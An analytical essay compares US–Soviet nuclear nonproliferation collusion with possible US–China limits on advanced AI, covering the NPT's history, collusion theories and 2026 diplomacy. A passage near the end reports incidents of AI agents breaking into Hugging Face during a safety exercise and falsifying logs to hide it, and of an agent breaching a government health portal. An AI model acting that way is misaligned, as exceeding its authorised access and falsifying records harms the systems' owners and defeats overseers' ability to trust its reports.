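# Could the United States and China jointly limit the spread of advanced AI? The US–Soviet nuclear precedent compared with today's conditions

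## The nuclear precedent and the AI question

From the 1960s to the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, although they were enemies. At their peak, their own arsenals held more than 60,000 nuclear weapons. They negotiated a draft treaty in private and then lobbied allies and neutral countries to accept it, as declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show. The treaty set no date for either of them to disarm. *Durable institution under fire?*, a study of the treaty's durability, describes the two as having colluded. Collusion here means that rival great powers impose limits on third states (all other countries, whether allies, neutrals or opponents) that they do not accept for themselves.

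The former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison brought the comparison between nuclear and AI arms control to a wide audience in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They called Washington and Moscow "duopolists" who shared an interest in slowing the spread of the bomb, and described the United States and China as the only two AI superpowers. Their proposals were modest: a meeting of the two presidents, a joint advisory group of scientists, and eventually an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. They did not ask the two governments to police anyone else. The closest they came was suggesting that each president explain how he keeps his country's companies from "exporting risks".

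*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, would have participating states regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits, and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that don't join. If Washington and Beijing both joined and enforced the rules, the result would look much like the nuclear arrangement.

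The two governments have agreed on much less so far. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) calls this their first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met again in November, Bessent reported a further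 understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding.

None of these measures sets limits on third states. They have no enforcement or verification, so War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the September agreements as confidence-building rather than arms control. Joint limits on the spread of AI are still only an idea, and the nuclear record is the main evidence that rivals can cooperate in this way.

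### Fissile material and the treaty of 1968

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the means to make them, to states that do not have them. Specialists sometimes call this horizontal proliferation, to distinguish it from vertical proliferation, the growth of existing arsenals.

A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs a workable design, precise conventional explosives and a way to deliver the weapon. The main difficulty is obtaining the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, without which no nuclear weapon works. When a neutron strikes an atom of this material, the atom splits and releases energy along with more neutrons, which split further atoms. In a large enough mass, this chain reaction grows uncontrollably within a fraction of a second.

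Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb as mined, because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has almost the same chemistry and is only about one percent heavier. Engineers use that small difference in mass to separate the two, typically by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 a little. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90 percent. Operators make plutonium by leaving uranium-238 in a running reactor, where some of it is converted, and then dissolving the intensely radioactive fuel to extract it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear plants, estimates that a first bomb could take as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium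 or 25 of uranium-235. The plants that produce this material are the expensive part of making a bomb. The wartime Manhattan Project spent most of its money on them and only a few percent at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators run the gas through more stages. Any agreement against proliferation therefore had to reach into civilian industry. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which states began to sign in 1968 and which entered into force in 1970, does so by dividing its members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. The text in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation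 of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives the two classes these duties:

| | Five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No ban on having them. Must not transfer them to anyone or help other states to make them (Article I) | Must not make them, receive them or seek help in making them (Article II) |
| Inspection | No duty to accept it | Must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use (Article III) |
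| Exports | May supply fissile material, or equipment for making it, to states without the bomb only under safeguards (Article III) | The same |
| Civilian nuclear energy | Right to it, and a duty to assist exchange (Article IV) | The same |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate "in good faith" towards it (Article VI) | The same |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice, if extraordinary events threaten supreme national interests (Article X) | The same |

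The cutoff date permanently closed the group of recognized nuclear-weapon states. India, which tested a device in 1974, could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. Italian officials complained of "second-class" status even before the signing. A US State Department analyst pointed out that a country could legally build everything it needed short of a bomb, withdraw, and then assemble one, a weakness that has worried officials ever since. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and has no enforcement provisions. Even so, Kissinger and Allison count 186 countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under it, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

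In the mid-1960s, US intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to develop nuclear weapons. Five more countries acquired them after 1968 (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea), and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states today. How much of that restraint the Non-Proliferation Treaty produced is disputed. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Etel Solingen, who credits the treaty regime with some successes but gives more weight to domestic politics, above all to leaders' concern for their political survival.

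### From rivalry over supply to joint control

The United States and the Soviet Union did not at first work together to limit the spread of nuclear technology. In 1946 Washington proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work. Moscow refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949. Through the 1950s both governments exported research reactors and know-how to win friends. According to a study of Soviet and Russian policy on the website of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, both contributed to the spread of atomic technology for political and ideological ends, and almost 20 years passed before most governments saw the danger.

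Weapons themselves were a partial exception. Each superpower at first kept its bombs to itself, but by the end of the decade that restraint was weakening too. Moscow promised to help China acquire nuclear weapons (Selezneva, 2025, *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*), then broke the promise. Washington considered a Multilateral Force, a jointly run NATO fleet with nuclear missiles, which would have given West Germany a part in nuclear decisions without control of its own weapons.

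The two sides' worries overlapped on West Germany, since Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all disliked the prospect of a German bomb. Kennedy's officials had begun to sound out Moscow and London about a treaty before 1963, and Ireland had raised the idea at the United Nations in 1959. China's first test in October 1964 raised the fear that India and Japan would follow. Moscow still would not sign a treaty that allowed for the Multilateral Force. Once Washington let that plan lapse in 1965, the two governments could present drafts to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which they chaired together.

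The American and Soviet co-chairmen did the serious drafting in private talks, and on August 24, 1967, they submitted identical texts. President Johnson (1967) openly acknowledged the inequality in the draft in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*. He said the question was no longer whether some states had the bomb and others did not, but whether nations would agree "to prevent a bad situation from becoming worse".

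The incomplete text had no article on disarmament. It also had no language on inspections, because the Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in Western Europe while the West Europeans preferred to inspect themselves. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* records the American co-chairman, William Foster, explaining at length to his Soviet counterpart the loopholes in Moscow's version of the safeguards article. Allies and non-aligned countries then won changes to the superpowers' drafts of January and March 1968. The State Department's history of the negotiations has a chapter on "Problem Countries", which include West Germany, Italy, Japan and Australia on the American side and Romania on the Soviet side. The treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968. France and China did not join until the 1990s.

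Coordination among suppliers came later. In May 1974 India exploded a device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year the main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. Those meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members still coordinate their export rules. According to *End of an Era* (Bidgood and Potter, 2021), cooperation against proliferation was widest in the mid-1970s and 1980s and continued, unevenly, for about a decade after the Soviet collapse.

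Much of that cooperation has since lapsed. Russia and China once helped negotiate limits on Iran's nuclear program and supported sanctions on North Korea's, but both now obstruct such efforts, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*. New START, the last treaty capping US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and that year's conference to review the NPT ended without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that governments can rebuild the superpower-era approach now that there are three nuclear "peers". The US–Soviet partnership that serves as the precedent took roughly fifteen years to build and depended on circumstances that did not last.

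### Chips, training and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these weights through a process called training. They start with random values, show the model a fragment of text, have it predict what comes next, measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this over trillions of words, then continue with other exercises, such as problems whose answers a computer can check.

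Training takes compute, which means computing power, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for the text-prediction stage is

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Take an imaginary model with one trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text. Its training would need about $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A specialized AI chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need some 7,000 years for that, so a developer would put about 26,000 such chips to work for 100 days. Only a handful of firms design or make chips of this class. In the proposals that Hatz reviews, they play the part that fissile material plays in nuclear control: the physical input that governments might ration.

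Running the finished model takes far less computation than training it. Each token of output takes about $2 \times N$ operations, so a thousand-token answer from the same model takes $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, some 45 billion times less than the training did. Serving millions of users, or running many copies on long tasks, still requires a great many chips. The weights would take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a couple of servers with eight chips each could hold them in memory and run them. Anyone with the file and that hardware can run the model without repeating the training. Unlike stolen plutonium, copied weights also remain in the owner's possession, so the theft creates a second copy of the model. Controlling who can train a frontier model is therefore not enough to control who can run one.

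### Six conditions

Critics of the nuclear comparison have long lists of differences. AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies lead its development, and it is hard to observe from outside. Hatz accepts these and argues that the comparison can still be useful, since finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That works best if one takes the precedent apart and asks of each piece whether it was really there in the nuclear case and whether it is there for AI. Six conditions matter most:

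1. **Two dominant powers with a common fear.** Two states far outweigh all others in the technology, and both expect to be worse off if it spreads.
2. **Control over allies.** Each great power can get its own side to go along, including allies that could build the technology themselves.
3. **Control of a scarce input.** The technology depends on something that few can supply, and the great powers can decide who receives it.
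4. **Slow diffusion.** Knowledge and finished products travel slowly enough for governments to negotiate rules and put them into effect.
5. **Detectable programs.** Outsiders can notice a forbidden effort in time to act, and can tell it from a permitted one.
6. **A partner that is not itself the target.** The two great powers direct their controls at third states, and neither uses the same controls to hold the other back.

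## Why rivals would enforce limits on third states together

The six conditions come from attempts to explain why the superpowers colluded. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer one explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Most earlier accounts described the Non-Proliferation Treaty as either a grand bargain or a cartel. In the grand bargain, states without the bomb agreed to stay without it in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of eventual disarmament. In the cartel, a small group of leading nuclear powers set rules for itself and stricter ones for outsiders.

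Coe and Vaynman think both accounts are needed, because a bargain can't restrain the few governments that want the bomb whatever the terms, and a cartel can't practically coerce every capable state. They use a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Their argument has three premises: proliferation disrupts alliances, coercion fails if the rival superpower rescues the target, and coercion is practical only if most states comply willingly.

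### Alliances, rescue and willing compliance

Coe and Vaynman believe the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty as early as the 1950s but held back because each still expected to gain from letting certain clients have the bomb. Experience with France and China changed the superpowers' minds by showing that a nuclear-armed ally needs its patron's protection less and is freer to defy it. An earlier version of Coe and Vaynman's paper, quoted in Miller (2015), describes the superpowers learning that states could "substitute nuclear weapons for their patronage".

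That explains why a superpower might restrain its own allies, but not why it would oppose the bomb for everyone when it could have armed two or three trusted friends and stopped the rest. Coe took up this question in a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) on Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*. Miller argues that China's test in 1964 convinced American officials that each new nuclear state would lead others to seek the bomb. Coe doubts that this effect was so strong. By 1974 six countries besides the United States had the bomb, and Washington still managed to stop most of the others.

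Coe argues that if the United States had helped its friends get nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have done the same for its own. President Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with nuclear weapons, and American officials later had a similar worry about South and North Korea. If both superpowers arm their friends, neither ends up far ahead and both lose influence over the states they have armed. Coe calls such policies "negative-sum". Both superpowers do better by opposing proliferation everywhere, provided that both do so.

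The proviso matters because a state under pressure looks for another patron. Miller finds that American sanctions stop a nuclear program when the threat is credible and the target depends heavily on the United States for trade, aid or troops. A government that can get these from the Soviet Union instead depends on Washington much less. Collusion therefore partly meant not offering help or reassurance to a state that the other superpower was pressing. It also protected each superpower from exploitation, since one that disciplined its allies alone would have left its rival free to arm others. The Gilpatric Committee, which President Johnson appointed to review proliferation policy, recognized that American efforts could succeed only with Soviet collusion.

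Even two superpowers can't coerce everyone. Coe and Vaynman suppose that most governments would rather live without the bomb in a world of few nuclear states than have it in a world of many. These governments comply willingly as long as they expect their neighbors to stay unarmed too, an expectation the historian Hal Brands stresses in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of recent nuclear scholarship. The superpowers therefore have only a few hold-outs to force, and forcing them makes restraint safe for the rest.

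To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman compiled a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and they report that the reactions fit their predictions. In a later summary of the American reactions, Coe wrote that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed proliferation to every state, including some that never sought weapons but that officials suspected of being interested or capable. Including those states makes the test stronger, because a study of only well-known nuclear programs would miss governments that gave up before they started.

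A government can oppose a program on the record and do little about it, though. Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, as saying that Washington still objected to Pakistan's program but "we will now set that aside for the time being". Coe and Vaynman also conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty regime substantially reduced proliferation. They base this conclusion on their theory, so it depends on whether they are right about what states would have done without enforcement.

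### The arithmetic of joint enforcement

A small example shows how the premises fit together. The numbers are invented and are not Coe and Vaynman's. Suppose that 20 states could build nuclear weapons, and that each superpower values their restraint at 30. To keep the sums simple, suppose too that the superpowers get this benefit only if they stop every hold-out. Coercing one state costs 4 in total if both press it, and they split the bill equally. It costs 10 if one superpower presses alone, because the target can lean on the other. With $h$ hold-outs, the net gain to each superpower from acting together is

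$$30 - 2h,$$

while a superpower that acts alone gets $30 - 10h$.

| Hold-outs | Cost to each, acting together | Net gain to each | Cost to one acting alone | Net gain to that one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | +26 | 20 | +10 |
| 5 | 10 | +20 | 50 | −20 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 | 150 | −120 |
| 20 | 40 | −10 | 200 | −170 |

With five hold-outs, coercion is worthwhile only if the two superpowers act together. Joint action breaks even at 15 hold-outs, so at least six of the 20 states must comply willingly before it is worthwhile. The cartel therefore needs the bargain to secure enough willing compliance.

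Cooperation is also fairly stable with five hold-outs. If one superpower stops pressing them, the other would have to bear a burden of 50 alone, so it stops too, and the first loses its gain of 20. The incentives are worse with only two hold-outs. Either superpower would gain from pressing them alone, so each is tempted to leave the work to the other and gain 30 without contributing.

The same arithmetic can represent the 1950s. If each superpower expected to gain 25 by arming its own friends, restraint would be worth only 5 on balance, too little to justify giving up 10 to police five hold-outs, even with a willing partner. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the trouble with France and China removed most of that expected gain.

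### Competition among suppliers

Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) starts with the countries that sell nuclear technology. Most states that built a bomb bought some of what they needed abroad. The dangerous purchases are plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium (reprocessing). When suppliers compete, a buyer can bargain for lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions on its use. A supplier that insists on strict inspections risks losing the contract.

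Gheorghe calls the great powers "thwarters" because they try to stop this competition. Their best tool is a suppliers' cartel whose members all refuse, with rare exceptions, to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, and require the same inspections for everything else they sell. Without such a cartel, sanctions, air strikes and threats to abandon an ally work poorly. A government whose plant has been destroyed can buy another if someone will sell it.

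Whether the great powers can run such a cartel depends mainly on how many of them there are and how fierce their rivalry is. A single dominant power has no equal to coordinate with. Two powers must coordinate, but each can watch the suppliers in its own camp. With more than two, some will leave the work to others, and any of them can block a decision it thinks would weaken its own position. Fierce rivalry makes the cartel harder to run because it gives each power reasons to undermine the others' efforts.

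Gheorghe turned this into five predictions and compared them with the record from 1945 to 2014. She traced who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Her sources included documents from 20 archives.

| Great powers | Their rivalry | Predicted control of supply | Predicted spread of the bomb | New nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Intense | Very weak | Sharp rise | No such period |
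| Two | Intense | Weak | Steep growth | 7 (1945–74) |
| Several | Mild | Limited | Moderate rise | No such period |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slowdown | 2 (1975–90) |
| One | None | Very strong | No growth | 1 gained, 1 gave up (1991–2014) |

The row for 1945–74 matters most for AI. Power was bipolar throughout this period, meaning that two states dominated, yet seven of the ten countries that ever built nuclear weapons built them then. Bipolarity alone was not enough to limit their spread, and the number of new nuclear states fell only after US–Soviet relations had relaxed.

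Two of the first seven states to get the bomb were the superpowers, which no cartel of theirs could have stopped. Without them, five states got it between 1950 and 1974, or one every five years, and two between 1975 and 1990, or one every eight. That is a modest drop, based on very few cases. Gheorghe also sets aside why governments want the bomb, so a fall in the number that wanted it after 1974 could also explain the drop. Her trade data support her argument better. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, and later exports were mostly reactors under inspection.

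*A subtle call to greatness*, a study of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent in 1995, supports her view about a single dominant power. It concludes that hold-outs could evade pressure while there were two superpowers, and that the United States could push harder once it was the only one. If that is right, US–Soviet collusion was less effective than Coe and Vaynman's model suggests.

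The prediction about several great powers is the least certain. The nuclear market did not operate under such conditions in the years Gheorghe studied, and she stopped at 2014 because she thought those conditions were just beginning. The closest evidence comes from the regular diplomatic meetings of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which had gone on for 11 years when Gibbons (2021) discussed them. All five say they have an interest in nonproliferation, but Gibbons finds that they have done little to repair the regime's weaknesses.

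### The mid-1960s or 1975

The two theories disagree by about a decade on when effective cooperation began. Coe and Vaynman date it to the mid-1960s, when both superpowers came to oppose proliferation to friends and enemies alike. Gheorghe dates it to 1975, when they began to build the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India's 1974 test therefore happened after collusion had begun in Coe and Vaynman's account, but while supply was still uncontrolled in Gheorghe's.

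Much of the disagreement arises because Coe and Vaynman look at how the superpowers treated states that might want the bomb, while Gheorghe looks at what such states could buy. Coe's reading of the record fits with hers. He suggests that the suppliers' group closed a gap in policy that the Indian test had exposed. By then both superpowers had opposed further proliferation for years, but they still lacked a way to stop Canada, France or West Germany from selling what a weapons program needed.

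### Parity and the German question

The historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded, but in his review for Maddux and Macdonald he doubts that the main cause was French defiance within NATO or China's quarrel with Moscow. He gives more weight to strategic parity, the point at which the Soviet Union could retaliate against an American attack by devastating the United States.

Nuti argues that the United States could safely share nuclear weapons with its allies while it was almost invulnerable. After the crises of 1956 and 1957 had shaken NATO, the Eisenhower administration placed some of these weapons in Europe to hold the alliance together. A congressional committee inspected American bases there in 1960 and found that US control over the weapons had become dangerously weak. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a careless ally could draw the United States into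 a war that would destroy it. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made that danger clear to the US and Soviet governments. Both needed to keep control of nuclear decisions and to settle the situation in Europe, and nonproliferation resulted partly from those needs.

Moscow's main concern was always West Germany. Nuti cites archival work by the historian Balazs Szalontai, who found a Soviet diplomat saying the treaty was "directed against the FRG", the Federal Republic of Germany, whose nuclear weapons would raise the danger of a third world war. The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow resented India's criticism of the treaty in 1967 and 1968 mainly because it might encourage similar resistance in West Germany. The Soviet Union did not criticize India's nuclear test in 1974. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear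 India might help to balance China.

In his exchange with Miller, Coe partly replies by listing what the Kennedy administration did from 1961, after France's first test and well before China's. It began to discourage allies from acquiring nuclear weapons and tried to persuade France to give up its own. It also installed electronic locks on American weapons in Europe, demanded a veto over the proposed NATO nuclear fleet, and supported the Irish resolution at the United Nations. The timing suggests that France influenced these policies. But according to Nuti, the United States was also coming to terms with its new vulnerability in these years, and fear of accidental war would explain the locks as well as annoyance with France would.

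Coe and Vaynman better explain why Washington opposed the bomb even for states that had nothing to do with the balance in Europe, while Nuti better explains Soviet behavior, especially the silence over India. The two accounts are also more compatible than the argument suggests, since a disobedient nuclear ally is more dangerous to a patron whose enemy can destroy it. Nuti is surely right that both superpowers relaxed their opposition when something more urgent came up, as the United States did with Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

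The two governments therefore didn't need to share a motive. Moscow wanted to keep the bomb from one country in particular, while Washington worried about it spreading to many. A general treaty served both aims, and cooperation was weakest where those aims differed.

### What an agreement on AI would need

For AI, as for nuclear weapons, joint enforcement benefits both powers if they both value other states' restraint, if together they can coerce those states with little loss to themselves, and if few states resist. The six conditions determine how far each of these requirements is met.

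Two dominant powers have reason to enforce limits together when they share a fear of the technology spreading. Each government must fear this enough to prefer that neither side's friends have the technology, despite what it could gain by arming its own. The fear could come from allies that grow too independent, as Coe and Vaynman suppose, or from mutual vulnerability, as Nuti does. The early period Gheorghe describes shows how easily rivalry can make arming friends the more attractive choice. Washington and Beijing could fear different countries, as Washington and Moscow did, provided that the same rules covered them all.

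How many states refuse limits depends partly on how much control the rivals have over their allies. Many of the states most able to build a dangerous technology belong to an alliance, and a patron can usually get them to accept limits more easily than an adversary could. If the United States couldn't persuade its own partners to accept limits on AI, China would have little reason to restrain other states.

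Control of a scarce input makes coercion easier. The example assumed a level of difficulty for stopping one state, but in practice the difficulty depends on whether that state can get what it needs from someone else. If several sellers are willing to supply it, stopping it through pressure alone becomes very hard.

The superpowers had time to organize the nuclear exporters because the bomb spread slowly. They had opposed proliferation in general for roughly ten years before they did so, and few countries managed to build a bomb in those years. If a dozen had, organizing the exporters would have achieved little. An arrangement on AI that took as long to build would depend on models and the knowledge behind them spreading no faster than reactors did.

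The two powers must also be able to detect a forbidden program, or they won't know which state to pressure. In 1977, for example, both pressured South Africa over a suspected nuclear test site. According to the theory, each power must also know whether the other is quietly helping the target, because otherwise a power that keeps its word can't tell whether it is being exploited.

These five conditions can partly make up for one another. The two powers can cope with more hold-outs if coercion puts very little burden on them, and with clumsy tools if nearly every state complies willingly. In the example, halving the joint burden of coercing a state would raise the break-even point from 15 hold-outs to 30, which is more than the number of capable states.

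The remaining condition, that the controls do not target either partner, is harder to compensate for. Neither theory lists it separately, because it could be assumed in the nuclear case. Both superpowers had large arsenals before they agreed to limit anyone else's, so controls on exports to third states denied them nothing they needed. Suppose instead that the controls in the example also held back one of the two partners, reducing its gain by 25. With five hold-outs, its gain of 20 becomes a loss of 5, and it leaves. The other power then faces the whole cost of 50 for a benefit of 30, so it stops enforcing too. The partner that left also has a reason to supply the hold-outs, because they could help it get around the controls.

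## Whether AI has two dominant powers with a common fear

The United States and China would have reason to jointly limit other countries' AI only if they were far ahead of everyone else and wanted to hold back the same countries. But two governments can dominate a technology and still be glad to see their friends acquire it, as the United States and the Soviet Union were with research reactors in the 1950s.

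### How many AI powers there are

Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) argued that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. Both governments now speak in similar terms. In May 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the countries "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In November President Trump announced that he and President Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

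Jane Vaynman, who helped develop the theory of nuclear collusion, and the political scientist Tristan Volpe conclude that a two-power arrangement like the one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be insufficient for AI. In their chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), they call the AI landscape "already more multipolar". They list the European Union with the United States and China as having significant capabilities, and they think private companies may do as much as states to shape how AI is used. They propose a wider cartel of leading states and firms.

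The two counts measure different things. Kissinger and Allison ask who can train the most capable models, while Vaynman and Volpe worry about who could build AI into weapons without outsiders noticing. Their cartel would mainly work to keep military AI recognizable. Many more countries can adapt a model for a drone than can train a leading one, and Vaynman and Volpe's chapter does little to support the idea that more than two countries can train leading models. Its main example of diffusion is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models compete with Western ones despite American chip controls. They take this as a sign that China and the United States are heading for rough parity, as one would expect in a world of two AI powers.

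Candidates for a third AI power include France, South Korea and the Gulf states. The French company Mistral and South Korean firms such as LG and Naver train their own large language models. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi publishes the Falcon family of models, and the Gulf states have the money and energy for very large data centers, though they fill them mostly with American chips. None of these developers has led at the frontier, so Kissinger and Allison's count of two powers still looks right for training.

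The United States and the Soviet Union weren't the only nuclear powers either. By 1968 Britain, France and China had a few hundred warheads between them, against the superpowers' tens of thousands. Those small arsenals didn't stop Washington and Moscow from drafting a treaty. Countries that exported nuclear technology but had no bomb, such as Canada and West Germany, were a bigger obstacle, and the superpowers needed their cooperation.

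The same could happen with AI. A developer a year behind the leaders can still give a hold-out roughly what the leaders had a year earlier. If several countries can do that, Washington and Beijing need those countries' cooperation despite their own dominance at the frontier. Gheorghe's warning about markets with several great powers would then partly apply.

Counting companies as powers is less convincing, because OpenAI and DeepSeek each operate under a government that could tell them what they may sell. But Washington and Beijing start with less control over AI than the US and Soviet governments had over nuclear weapons, which they owned. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two countries would each first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. Until each has one, neither can promise the other much about what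 its companies will do.

The United States and China also differ in strength. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees an American advantage but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Treasury Secretary Bessent says the Chinese are "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Soviet Union was also well behind in warheads when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, so a gap doesn't rule out collusion. The gap matters more if the weaker power expects joint rules to preserve it.

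### Whose AI each government fears

The superpowers' main fears about the spread of nuclear weapons all concerned particular states, but most of the fears officials and scholars now express about AI are not about any particular state.

| Fear | Whom it gives a reason to restrain |
|---|---|
| A West German bomb | One country |
| A nuclear-armed ally that starts a war | Each superpower's own allies |
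| Clients that no longer need protection | Allies and friends |
| Small groups that use AI for biological or cyber attacks | Criminals, and anyone who lets them have a capable model |
| AI agents that act outside human control | Developers of the most capable models |
| An AI-related cyber incident that looks like an attack | Nobody, if the two governments can talk quickly |

A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, describes how AI could give small groups or individuals biological capabilities that once required an advanced state laboratory. It argues that this would benefit neither China nor the United States. The American political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar view in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He doubts that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence between great powers, and expects the main danger to come from the spread of weapons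 of mass destruction to individuals and private groups.

Both presidents worry, at least in public, about humans losing control of AI. According to the official Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Trump said that superintelligence "may be too super".

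Recent accidents have made this fear more concrete without giving the two powers more reason to fear third states. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Both cases involved models from an American company, and the victim in the second was an American ally. So far the leading powers' AI has been a greater danger to third states than the reverse.

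Cooperation of this kind has a Cold War precedent in US–Soviet discussions of nuclear security, not in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kissinger and Allison recall that Washington and Moscow each worried that terrorists or rogue officials inside the other's territory might get hold of a weapon. Both found it in their interest to discuss the danger and describe the practices they used against it, and neither had to coerce anyone else. Teng, an expert quoted in China Daily, draws his parallel from these discussions. He would limit cooperation to shared risks such as cybercrime, attacks by non-state actors, safety testing and the protection of critical infrastructure.

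Fear of criminals can still lead governments to make demands on other states. After the September 2001 attacks, governments worried that terrorists would acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In 2004 the UN Security Council, with American, Russian and Chinese votes, adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to pass laws and controls to keep such weapons from terrorists. AI could lead to similar demands. If a company in a third state offered a model good enough to help someone make a pathogen, Washington and Beijing would both want that state to stop the company.

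But Resolution 1540 binds the great powers as well as everyone else. A criminal can misuse an American or Chinese model as easily as a French one, so the natural remedy is a safety rule for all developers of such models. Collusion, in the sense used here, also requires a belief that it is tolerable for the United States and China to have the technology but intolerable for other countries to have it. The superpowers held that belief about nuclear weapons, but neither Washington nor Beijing has expressed it about AI.

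The United States and China may lack a common fear partly because there is no third state to restrain if only they can train the most dangerous models. American officials in the 1960s worried about countries that had not built a bomb, but they knew from intelligence reports which ones had the means and the motive. A French or Emirati model that matched the leading ones might lead to a similar list of countries to worry about in AI. By then the two governments would have less time to agree on a response.

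Washington's more immediate fear is of AI in the hands of China, its prospective partner. According to The Straits Times, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. He thought the best defense was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

### The dialogue of 2026

The two governments' talks are the best available evidence of what they want from each other. Their first official dialogue on AI, in May 2024 under President Biden, led to no concrete cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The dialogue then lapsed for two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls this gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents with frontier systems.

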